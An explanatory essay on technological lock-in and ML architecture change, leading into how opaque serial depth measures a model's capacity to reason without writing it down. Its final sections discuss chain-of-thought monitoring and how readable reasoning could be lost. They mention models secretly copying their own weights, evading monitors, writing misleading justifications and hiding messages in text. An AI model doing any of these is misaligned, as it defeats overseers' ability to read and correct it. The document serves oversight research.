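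Languages that prevent most memory errors have existed for decades. But many check memory while the program runs, which slows it down and gives programmers less control, and anyone who adopted one still had to connect new code to a large and growing body of C code. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, makes most of its checks before the program runs and gives programmers about as much control as C does. Google announced support for Rust in Android in 2021.

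The results are unusually good for a retrofit. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google found 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over the same period, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), published in November, put that year's share below 20% for the first time. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, so the drop in share doesn't just reflect a rise in other kinds of fault.

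Google did this without rewriting most of its old code. Engineers find and fix old mistakes over time, so most of the danger comes from fairly new code. Suppose each year's new C++ adds 100 vulnerabilities and engineers remove a quarter of the existing ones each year. The total settles at 400. If all new code then becomes safe and engineers keep fixing the old code at the same rate, the total falls to 300 after one year, 225 after two and about 95 after five.

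Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, against roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure rests on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even with fifty times as many flaws, the rate would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

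Rust also saved work. Google's engineers had to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Google was assessing its own decision and didn't assign projects to languages at random, though it did compare changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers. If the figures are roughly right, new Android code now takes less work in the safer language, so the switch to Rust is a less demanding test of whether companies will pay for safety than it first appears.

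Old code is still a problem. Vander Stoep expects C and C++ to persist. Even in Android's Rust code, about 4% is in sections where programmers have switched off some of the checks. The firmware of Google's Pixel modems contains tens of megabytes of C and C++, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*. In 2026 Google added one Rust component to the firmware to read internet address data that an attacker might control.

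An earlier attempt to make programmers use a safer language went badly. In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense adopted Ada, which checks for many memory errors, and in 1991 Congress required the department to use it wherever this was cost-effective. Commercial programmers mostly chose C and C++, so those languages had more tools and experienced programmers. The department dropped its requirement in 1997. Ada is still used in aircraft and railway systems, where customers will pay to avoid failures that can kill people.

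### Which features frontier models share

Reactors, keyboards and programming languages differ most in how soon a better design can reach the people who need it and in who has a reason to pay for it.

| | Reactors | Keyboards | Programming languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product life | 40 to 80 years | Years for a machine, a career for a typist's habits | Often decades for old code |
| Can new units differ from old ones? | Yes, but a new design needs a licence and an expensive first plant | Machines can easily, but typists must retrain | Yes, if new code can work with old code |
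| Who pays for the improvement? | Plant owners and their customers, while the public carries part of the accident risk | Employers or typists (the improvement is speed, not safety) | The software company, which may save money overall |
| Did a regulator or large buyer intervene? | The Navy and the government backed light water, and a regulator later ordered safety upgrades | The Navy tested Dvorak, and the government's purchasing agency rejected it | The Pentagon required Ada for a time, and the US National Security Agency recommended safe languages in 2022 |

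Frontier models are most like new Android code. Developers retrain so often that they could correct a mistake in the next generation instead of waiting forty years for old units to wear out, but they could drop an inspectable design just as quickly. They also carry over less from one model to the next than Android did with its old C code. They mainly keep experience and software, which are closer to the typists' skills.

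AI development is closer to the reactor industry in having few producers. Google could change Android's direction largely by changing what its own engineers wrote, and a frontier developer has similar control over its models. But a single customer can push an industry with few producers towards a design that suits its own needs. The Navy wanted a reactor that would fit in a submarine, and power companies ended up using the same type. A large customer that wanted AI systems to answer as fast and cheaply as possible might similarly push developers towards latent reasoning, without giving much thought to oversight.

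AI developers have less incentive to adopt inspectable designs than Google had to adopt Rust for Android. Google paid for the switch and gained from fewer faulty changes, whereas much of the benefit of inspecting AI models goes to outsiders, as with reactor safety. Customers can also count the vulnerabilities in a phone, but it may be hard to see from outside that a model's reasoning has become less readable. Inspectable designs would therefore do best if someone found an equivalent of Rust, a design that developers would want even if they cared only about performance.

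### How much selected cases can prove

These cases are not a random sample. QWERTY became famous because it looked like a bad choice that had survived, and poor designs that disappeared quickly attract fewer historians. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because a good design that never received funding leaves no performance record, so nobody can show that ignoring it was a mistake.

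Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan avoided some of these problems by studying the question in laboratory markets. In their 2009 experiments, which Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes, they found no case of participants getting stuck with an inferior product. This counts against the idea that lock-in is common whenever people benefit from making the same choice. But people in a laboratory don't spend years acquiring skills and equipment that they would lose by switching, and in all three histories those investments were a major cause of lock-in.

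Historical cases are better for refuting sweeping claims than for estimating probabilities. Android refutes the claim that a large stock of unsafe code makes an unsafe design permanent. The AP1000 shows that engineers can add safety to a design long after it has come to dominate, though perhaps too late for most of the units in use. We can't estimate from either case how likely developers are to keep an inspectable AI design under competition. Ada is the closest parallel because its main customer stopped requiring a safer design after the rest of the market had chosen other languages. But it is a single case, and Ada's supporters never had the option of persuading just a handful of companies.

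## How quickly machine learning has changed its designs

Since 2017, frontier developers have adopted some new designs within months, left others unused for years, and kept a few basic features throughout. How long an inspectable design will last depends partly on whether its safety comes from the features that change or the ones that stay.

### From first paper to general use

Before 2017, the best language systems were recurrent neural networks, mostly LSTMs. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time, updating a list of numbers that summarizes what it has read. In June 2017, researchers at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, a design that replaced this sequential processing with attention. The transformer immediately set records in machine translation. Google's BERT, also a transformer, took the lead on general tests of language understanding in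 October 2018, and by the end of 2019 nearly all leading language models were transformers.

The next change was to use only part of the network for each token. A dense transformer uses every weight for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 31.6 billion weights that uses only 3.2 billion of them at a time. The basic idea dates from 1991, and in January 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues published the version that language models use. Few laboratories outside Google made much use of it until the French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023. By August 2025, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI had all released mixture-of-experts models.

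Reinforcement learning on reasoning spread fastest. In March 2022, a method called STaR trained a model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed how much large-scale reinforcement learning could improve a model's reasoning. Google released an experimental reasoning model that December, DeepSeek published R1 and its method in January 2025, and Anthropic and xAI released theirs in February.

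| Change | First paper | First leading system | General adoption | From paper to leading system | From leading system to general adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks to transformers | June 2017 | BERT, October 2018 | End of 2019 | 16 months | About 14 months |
| Dense models to mixtures of experts | January 2017 | Mixtral, December 2023 | August 2025 | 83 months | About 20 months |
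| Pretraining alone to reinforcement learning on reasoning | March 2022 | o1, September 2024 | February 2025 | 30 months | About 5 months |
| Full attention to hybrids with linear attention | June 2020 | MiniMax-Text-01, January 2025 | Not by September 2026 | 55 months | At least 20 months |

The adoption dates are approximate because no single event marks when a design becomes widely used, and because developers keep some designs secret. OpenAI never confirmed press reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a mixture of experts. If it was, a leading system used that design nine months earlier than the date given here.

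Developers copied each other much faster than they took up ideas from papers. Published ideas took from 16 months to almost seven years to have their first big success. In the three changes that became general, most competitors followed within 5 to 20 months of that success. Research on latent reasoning could also sit unused for years and then spread within a year or so of one company showing that it works at scale.

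Reinforcement learning probably spread quickly because developers could apply it to models they had already pretrained, whereas a new architecture usually requires a new pretraining run.

### Hybrid attention and MiniMax's reversals

With full attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention instead merges the earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size. This takes much less computation for long texts, but the model can no longer look up individual earlier tokens exactly. A hybrid model uses linear attention or something similar in most layers and full attention in the rest. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) traces these models to Jamba, which the company AI21 released in 2024.

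Some large developers have since adopted hybrids. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes two from China, Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Kimi Linear replaces most full-attention layers, and Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for every full one in models of up to 397 billion weights. Nvidia's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a model family with only a few attention layers. Most of the other layers are mixture-of-experts or Mamba-2 layers, and the Mamba-2 layers, like linear attention, keep a fixed-size summary. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia claims its 550-billion-weight version generates text five times as fast as other leading open models with similar accuracy.

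The Chinese company MiniMax moved in the opposite direction, from a hybrid in MiniMax-Text-01 to full attention in every layer of its next main model, M2. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gave the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax posted on 30 October 2025. The hybrid had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, and the company noticed only at larger scale that it was worse at problems with several linked steps. Engineers then devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed, but Sun didn't trust the test to predict performance at still larger scales.

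MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention, which limits attention in some layers to nearby tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that this lowered the score on one retrieval test from 90 to 72 with texts of 128,000 tokens, though both versions scored 99 with texts of 32,000. After further training, the sliding-window model also scored lower on software repair (50.2 against 54.7) but higher on some shorter tasks.

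These sliding-window models began pretraining with full attention and switched partway through. Sun thought this was part of the problem, because a network learns many of its retrieval patterns early in pretraining and later training hardly changes them. If that is right, path dependence occurs within a single network as well as across the industry.

That same month, *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It measured how well models of each kind predicted text at different computing budgets, and found that hybrids consistently did better. Both results may be right, because average prediction error covers every token in a text and can be low even in a model that struggles with the few tokens that depend on long chains of reasoning.

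By June 2026 MiniMax had changed its design again, using sparse attention in its M3 model. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A small component scores blocks of earlier text using little computation, and the main network then attends only to the 16 highest-scoring blocks of 128 tokens each, or 2,048 tokens in all. The researchers trained a 109-billion-weight model with and without sparse attention and found similar benchmark results. With a million tokens of text, the sparse version needed 28.4 times less computation for attention per token.

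Lai and colleagues also converted models pretrained with full attention, with almost no loss in performance. Their method probably worked better than the sliding window because the converted model can still retrieve any earlier token. Switching to a closely related design can therefore cost much less than a new pretraining run.

MiniMax used three attention designs in 17 months, which isn't unusual. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compiled 59 records of model releases from 14 lineages between 2022 and September 2026. They found that designs became more varied and that DeepSeek and Qwen also changed direction. The survey covers only published architectures, so it doesn't show whether companies that keep theirs secret have converged on similar designs.

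So far, these design changes have not made models much harder to inspect. A linear-attention layer passes a summary from token to token without turning it into text, but the updates are simple enough for a chip to process many tokens in parallel, so the summary should add far fewer sequential steps than an LSTM's does.

### What has stayed the same

Developers still train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. They still begin with pretraining on an enormous amount of text. M2 was pretrained on 29.2 trillion tokens and Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion before reinforcement learning. Both models process and generate text as tokens, and both run on chips built for matrix multiplication, the operation that combines a layer's inputs with its weights.

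Attention has also lasted, though in a reduced role. Hybrid models keep some full-attention layers because models without any are worse at retrieving details. Tan and colleagues compared 11 of the strongest open-weight models and found that looking up individual earlier tokens was still important.

Sheffield and colleagues found similar continuity in opaque serial depth, the limit on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. This limit has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years, and they expect that to continue if developers only make ordinary transformers larger.

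### The hardware lottery

Chips may explain why some design features last while others come and go. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the term that Maas later used and explained how an idea can beat a better one because it suits the available chips and software.

Her argument starts with the cost of chips. A new one typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and makes commercial sense only if people will use it for the same purpose for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for methods that already have paying users. Methods suited to those chips train quickly and give good results, while others look like failures. The successful methods attract more users, chip makers tune the next generation of chips to them, and trying anything else becomes more expensive.

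Neural networks lost out to other approaches for decades. By the end of the 1980s researchers had the main algorithms, including backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to an error. But neural networks need vast numbers of multiplications at once, and the processors of the day worked through instructions largely one at a time. Graphics processors could do the multiplications in parallel. Hooker notes that a Google team used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

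Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to know LISP and Prolog, which suit systems of logical rules but are awkward for neural networks. Capsule networks, a later proposal for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. Hooker accepts that nobody can be sure whether such an idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

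The transformer was a winner of this lottery. During training, an LSTM must process one token before starting the next, while a transformer can process a whole text at once, which uses more of a graphics processor's capacity. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how this advantage led to larger implementations, better tools and more investment, until the transformer's dominance could look theoretically necessary.

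Hardware also happened to favour inspectable designs. An LSTM can carry a long chain of computation through a text without writing any of it down. The transformer dropped that chain to gain speed, so later models had to write out long reasoning. Feeding a model's internal numbers back in as input restores the chain but makes pretraining somewhat slower. That slowdown discourages such designs only to a limited extent, because every model has to generate text one token at a time, including during reinforcement learning. Looped transformers also use the same matrix multiplications as ordinary ones, so they don't have the disadvantage on current chips that capsule networks had.

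### Are chips tying developers to the transformer?

Chips have become more specialised since Hooker wrote. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) dates the shift to 2022, when Nvidia's Hopper chips included a component called the Transformer Engine. It also reports that new hardware takes two to three years to develop, which is too slow to keep up with changes in model architecture. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists start-ups designing chips specifically for transformers, including Etched and d-Matrix.

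Some proposals go further. *Exstill* (2026) fixes a single model architecture in the chip and leaves only the weights changeable, so the owner could install a newly trained model only if it had the same architecture. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes building the weights into the chip permanently as well. It argues for this partly on the grounds that companies increasingly standardise on one dominant architecture. That claim is hard to reconcile with the variety that Tan and colleagues found a year later.

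If chips like these became common, they could make a design much harder to replace than today's hardware does. That would help overseers if the design were an ordinary transformer but hurt them if it were a latent-reasoning one.

Current chips are less tied to transformers than names like "Transformer Engine" suggest. Nvidia, which makes the most popular chips, builds its own Nemotron models mostly from layers other than attention. Mamba-2, a rival to the transformer, suits the hardware because its researchers found a way to express its calculations as matrix multiplications. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialised chips could still lead researchers to neglect other approaches, such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it token by token. However, the evidence so far is that chips strongly favour matrix multiplication but favour transformers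 only slightly over their close relatives.

Software for running models seems to have been a bigger obstacle to hybrids. LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025) announced that SGLang, a popular program for running language models, supported M2 from the day it came out. Linear attention was harder to support. Sun wrote that in theory it costs less to run than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but that engineers still had to make it work with several standard ways of saving money. One of these is prefix caching, in which a server stores its work on the start of a conversation to avoid repeating it for every reply.

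Sun expected engineers to solve these problems, and Nvidia released its first Nemotron 3 model less than two months later. MiniMax's sparse attention avoided many of the problems by reusing existing software. Missing software can evidently delay a design, but a company that wants the design enough can write it itself.

### Where the gains came from

Whether chips and software can hold back a better design depends on how much better it is. An earlier study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated which changes were responsible.

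Researchers started with a small transformer and removed modern improvements one by one, measuring how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements had cut the computing needed by less than half. Together, the tested improvements and the switch from LSTMs to transformers reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so many of the improvements evidently overlap.

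Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, from about 1.6 million weights to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one. If the trend continued up to 2023 computing budgets, the advantage would be 352-fold.

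The other change that mattered more at large scale was a new rule for dividing computing between model size and training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had recommended putting most of any increase into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that developers should increase size and data equally, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate was worth another 3.7 times. The remaining improvements they counted contributed about 2.6 times, for a total of roughly

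352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The researchers' unrounded figure is 3,360. Because these gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. On that measure, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

These percentages depend on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments were thousands of times smaller than those of 2023, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. When the researchers varied the difference between the two trends by 25% up or down, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. The study stops at 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning on reasoning. It also can't explain the factor of 6.5 between its total and the earlier estimate.

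If the finding is roughly right, it supports the sceptics of lock-in. The study estimates that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 77 at 2017 compute budgets, and a rival design with a gain that large will overcome almost any obstacle to switching. But only one architectural change in eleven years was that large. Most of the others cut compute by less than a factor of two, and a developer could forgo a gain of that size to keep a design inspectable without falling far behind.

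The study also suggests that large changes are hard to predict, because a design whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small test. MiniMax found that the reverse can happen too, with a design doing well at small scale and disappointing at larger scale. Small trials of a rival architecture therefore reduce the risk of switching less than they seem to.

### When the next paradigm might arrive

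In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander responds to people who think powerful AI is far off because it will need a new paradigm. He lists the discoveries that led to today's models, including deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and test-time compute (longer reasoning before an answer) in 2024. He then estimates how long the next one will take using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years has an even chance of lasting another *a* years.

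One common version of the rule puts the chance that it will be replaced within the next *t* years at

*t*/(*a* + *t*).

The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for something equally important is nine years. The same formula gives an 18% chance that it arrives within two years, 25% within three and 36% within five.

The only information about AI that the rule uses is a date, and the answer depends heavily on which date we choose. If we count from test-time compute in 2024, we would expect the next change of that size in about two years. Alexander offers the rule as an upper bound on the wait, since there are many more researchers than before and AI systems may soon speed up their work.

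He also argues that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while more computing still improves the results of the current one. When it no longer does, he expects them to try the alternatives they already have, and progress to resume from where it left off. The record partly supports him. Developers added reinforcement learning on reasoning to pretrained transformers, starting from papers that were already two years old. But Nvidia, Alibaba and MiniMax all changed their attention designs while ordinary transformers were still improving, to save money on long texts.

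Even if new paradigms build on old ones, they may not keep the features that made the old ones inspectable. A developer could keep pretraining, attention and gradient descent but feed the last layer's activations back into the first, which would remove most of the need to write reasoning down. Alexander might not count this as a new paradigm. Estimates of when the transformer will be replaced could therefore overstate how long readable reasoning will last.

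### How long a window of choice might be

In recent years, developers have changed the form of attention and the methods of reinforcement learning within two-year periods, sometimes more than once. They took longer to adopt mixtures of experts, but the design spread in under two years after Mixtral succeeded. Since at least 2018, they have kept using gradient descent, pretraining on text, some attention, and chips for matrix multiplication.

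Readable reasoning depends both on designs that have lasted and on designs that change often. Models need to write out their reasoning because of the transformer, and they use ordinary language mainly because of pretraining. Developers have kept both since at least 2018. But they revise reinforcement learning with nearly every model, and it can cause the words to drift from their ordinary meanings. Developers may therefore have only one or two model generations in which to protect those meanings, even if the transformer lasts another decade.

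The window for keeping the current architecture is probably longer, but its end is harder to predict. It could stay open for years while latent-reasoning designs remain in research papers. Once a leading company shows that one of them works much better at full scale, past changes suggest that most competitors will follow within 5 to 20 months. Shared rules would have to be largely ready before that demonstration, because new chips alone take two to three years to develop and a company that has just fallen behind has the strongest reason to switch.

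## Measuring how much a model can reason without writing it down

Overseers can read a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, a group of about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, gave two reasons why models write out their reasoning. The first is necessity. Hard tasks take more sequential steps than a transformer can do in one pass, so the model has to use its chain of thought as working memory. The second is propensity. Models often write out their reasoning even when a task doesn't require it.

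Necessity is safer to rely on than habit. A model that learns people are reading its reasoning might lose the habit of writing out its thoughts, but it would still need somewhere to put its intermediate results. Nobody knows how much of the misbehaviour that monitors now catch is visible only because of habit.

Even if a model has to write down some of its reasoning to do a task, it could write down the innocent parts and do the incriminating parts internally. Some harmful acts may also need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst ones do need it, particularly those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model secretly copying its own weights out of a company, but they call this an open question.

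### How readable reasoning could be lost

Korbak and colleagues describe four ways in which developers could lose readable reasoning:

- **More reinforcement learning.** Human text and human ratings used to supply nearly all the pressure on a model's language. In earlier research, models trained on rewards for correct answers drifted away from readable English.
- **Direct training on the chain of thought.** Developers may reward reasoning that is shorter, more valid or less offensive. The text may then become a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer, though such training could also make the model reason more safely.
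- **Indirect pressure.** The same weights usually produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good can make the reasoning look good too. Engineers who use a monitor to find and fix loopholes in training may also, over several training runs, end up favouring models that the monitor doesn't catch.
- **New architectures.** A model that reasons in its internal numbers might not need to put any of its thoughts into words.

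Changes in training affect what a model's written reasoning means or leaves out, but an ordinary transformer still has to write something. Only a new architecture can remove that need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth to measure how much an architecture reduces it.

### Counting the steps in a calculation

To measure how much a model can reason without writing it down, Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the whole network down into a circuit of very simple operations, called gates. Each gate combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Counting layers would be simplest, but engineers don't agree on what a layer is, and some would count the operations that rescale numbers between layers. Layers also differ in how much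 sequential work they do, since an attention layer does more than a plain multiplication by weights.

Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth counts only the steps that have to happen in sequence. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding *n* numbers has a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up. A transformer can do billions of multiplications in a pass and still be shallow because so many of them don't depend on each other.

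Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so its depth is that of the shallowest one:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of length(*P*)).

The definition excludes circuits that are vastly larger than the network, because otherwise a giant lookup table of every possible answer would make any network look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is practically impossible, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

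To turn depth into *opaque* depth, researchers mark the points in the calculation that people can read. In an ordinary transformer, these are the tokens. The procedure is then:

1. Start at a readable point and trace back through every operation that contributed to it.
2. Stop each path at the previous readable point.
3. Add up the depth along each path, counting ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ for a sum of *n* numbers, and keep the largest total.
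4. Repeat for every readable point. The largest result is an upper bound on the opaque serial depth.

There is some mathematical reason to expect that low depth limits what a model can do in secret. If widely believed conjectures are true, some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of sequential steps cannot be solved by any shallow circuit of reasonable size. One such problem is planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. But these mathematical results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so we can't use them to work out how deep a model must be to plot something in particular.

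### From a tiny network to Gemma

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Layer | Multiplying | Adding | Replacing negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
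| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

If each hidden layer had 1,024 neurons instead of four, each sum would have a depth of 10 instead of 2. The whole network would have a depth of 25, less than three times that of the smaller network, despite having over 40,000 times as many weights.

The same method works for real models. The smallest version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 has a billion weights in 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the nearest 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four cover the whole text and have a depth of 181 each at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Converting tokens into numbers and back adds 48, which gives

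22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

Doubling the length of the text would add only 8 to this bound. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion weights, has a bound of 11,662, about 2.6 times as high.

Calculating these bounds by hand can take several hours per model. The researchers released a program that calculates them in seconds from the model's code, but its bounds are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts.

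They used this program to suggest that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones. It gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion weights and 11,268 for the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3. But the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and the researchers measured it on 512 tokens of text instead of 128,000. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in Google's next generation of models. They calculated a bound of 21,235 for the 26-billion-weight mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for the dense 31-billion-weight version. A developer therefore can't assume that using experts will keep depth low.

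### How depth grows in other architectures

The formulas Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived for several architectures are more informative than any single bound. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the length of each token's list of numbers, and *K* the number of latent reasoning steps. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Architecture | Depth grows in proportion to | Effect of longer reasoning |
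|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | Depth barely rises |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | Depth rises by a fixed amount per token |
| Continuous chain of thought | *L K* (log *T* + log *D*) | Each step adds the depth of a full pass |
| Lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in these terms | Depth rises each time the model reads, processes and rewrites the memory |

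Attention can fetch information from any distance in one layer, so a longer text only makes the sums larger. In a recurrent network such as an LSTM, each token adds a sequential step. Each thought in a continuous chain of thought adds many more sequential steps, because the whole network runs again.

Looped transformers fall in between. Running all the layers *k* times before each token makes the model about *k* times as deep. However, Sheffield and colleagues warn about a variant that shares stored attention data between loops, which lets an early loop on one token read the results of a late loop on the previous token. Information can then pass along the whole text without going through the words, so depth grows with every token even if each token gets few loops.

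### Which steps count as readable

All of these figures depend on which points people mark as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two kinds of evidence that a point is readable. People should be able to answer questions about the model's reasoning from the contents of that point, and training should have pushed those contents towards human language more strongly than towards anything else. Researchers can also paraphrase the text. If the model then does much worse, it may have been relying on something that people can't see, although unfamiliar wording can also make a model perform worse.

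DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts 256 tokens at once and revises them over several rounds, shows how much depends on this decision. Between rounds it passes on its draft and a list of numbers for each position. If people can't read those numbers, its depth is up to 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model it is based on. If they can, it is 23,571, only 1.1 times as high. (The larger figure assumes 48 rounds, and the model usually stops after 12 to 16.)

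To find out which figure is more realistic, Engels and colleagues removed nearly all the information in those numbers. They kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position or, in another version, only tokens with a probability above 3%. Neither version did worse on benchmarks. In 800 conversations, most of the tokens above the probability threshold were guesses at nearby parts of the final text, though many of the eight most likely tokens were hard to interpret. The researchers lean towards the lower figure but acknowledge that their evidence isn't conclusive.

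Sheffield and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, still classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth design. They doubt that this kind of interpretation can replace readable reasoning, and expect it to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues warn that different training could make a similar model much more opaque. The lower figure therefore applies to only one trained model, and a developer who chose text diffusion because of it would be relying on the next model turning out the same way.

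### Redwood's version

Redwood Research published a more specific definition of a readable point on its blog in September 2026, and Sheffield and colleagues later turned it into a paper. They call such a point natural-language-rooted, or NL-rooted for short. It has to meet three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce material that people understand at that point. Code and images count as well as prose.
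- The model can produce only outputs whose meanings come from that pretraining. Invented tokens, blends of several tokens and raw internal numbers all fail this condition.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the output as another kind of data. For example, a developer might translate a model's internal numbers into text and back between steps. If the text preserved the numbers almost perfectly, it would just be a code for them.

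Training also must not send corrections backwards through the text, as it does through a network's layers, because this could give the words meanings no human would recognise.

A variant of the measure uses gates that can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can replace several in the original version. This lowers the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model from 4,490 to 1,954 without any change to the model. Figures for different models are therefore comparable only if researchers calculated them in the same way.

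For an ordinary transformer with *L* layers, *d* numbers per token and a text of *S* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17).

Most of this comes from six sums in each layer. Here they are for *d* = 8,192 and *S* = 131,072:

| Step in each layer | Numbers to add | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing each token for attention | 8,192 | 13 |
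| Comparing one token with another | 128 | 7 |
| Collecting information from earlier tokens | 131,072 | 17 |
| Merging the results of attention | 8,192 | 13 |
| Expanding each token's list | 8,192 | 13 |
| Shrinking it again | 32,768 | 15 |
| Other operations | | 8 |
| Total | | 86 |

A model with 60 such layers has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling *d* would add only 240 to this depth. Running all the layers twice would raise it to about 10,320, and 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would raise it to about 5.2 million. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 by this measure.

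Among these models, depth has risen roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of weights they use per token. Sheffield and colleagues combine this trend with the assumptions that the computing used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year and that developers follow the Chinchilla rule, under which the number of weights grows with the square root of that computing. Under these assumptions, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 a year and doubles about every three and a half years. Running all the layers twice would therefore add as much depth as about three and a half years of ordinary scaling, and using 1,000 latent steps would add as much as about 34 years.

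Two Chinese models are deeper than their number of layers suggests. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers and runs twice in each of the model's 61 layers. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, or about 12,200 in all. But the procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so no reasoning can be hidden in it. Sheffield and colleagues attribute this result to a flaw in their definition of depth, which counts the steps on a path but not how much computing happens in each. Without the rescaling, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

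The concern is harder to dismiss for Kimi K3, which uses a form of linear attention whose updates involve learned weights. The added depth is moderate because chips can process those updates in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues find this added depth somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from extra layers.

### What a low figure doesn't rule out

A shallow model can still mislead people about how it reached an answer. It could reach the answer internally and then write a plausible justification, if the real reasoning fits into single forward passes. It could also hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Theorists have shown that transformers can do this undetectably, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a developer who tried to train a model to do it would eventually succeed.

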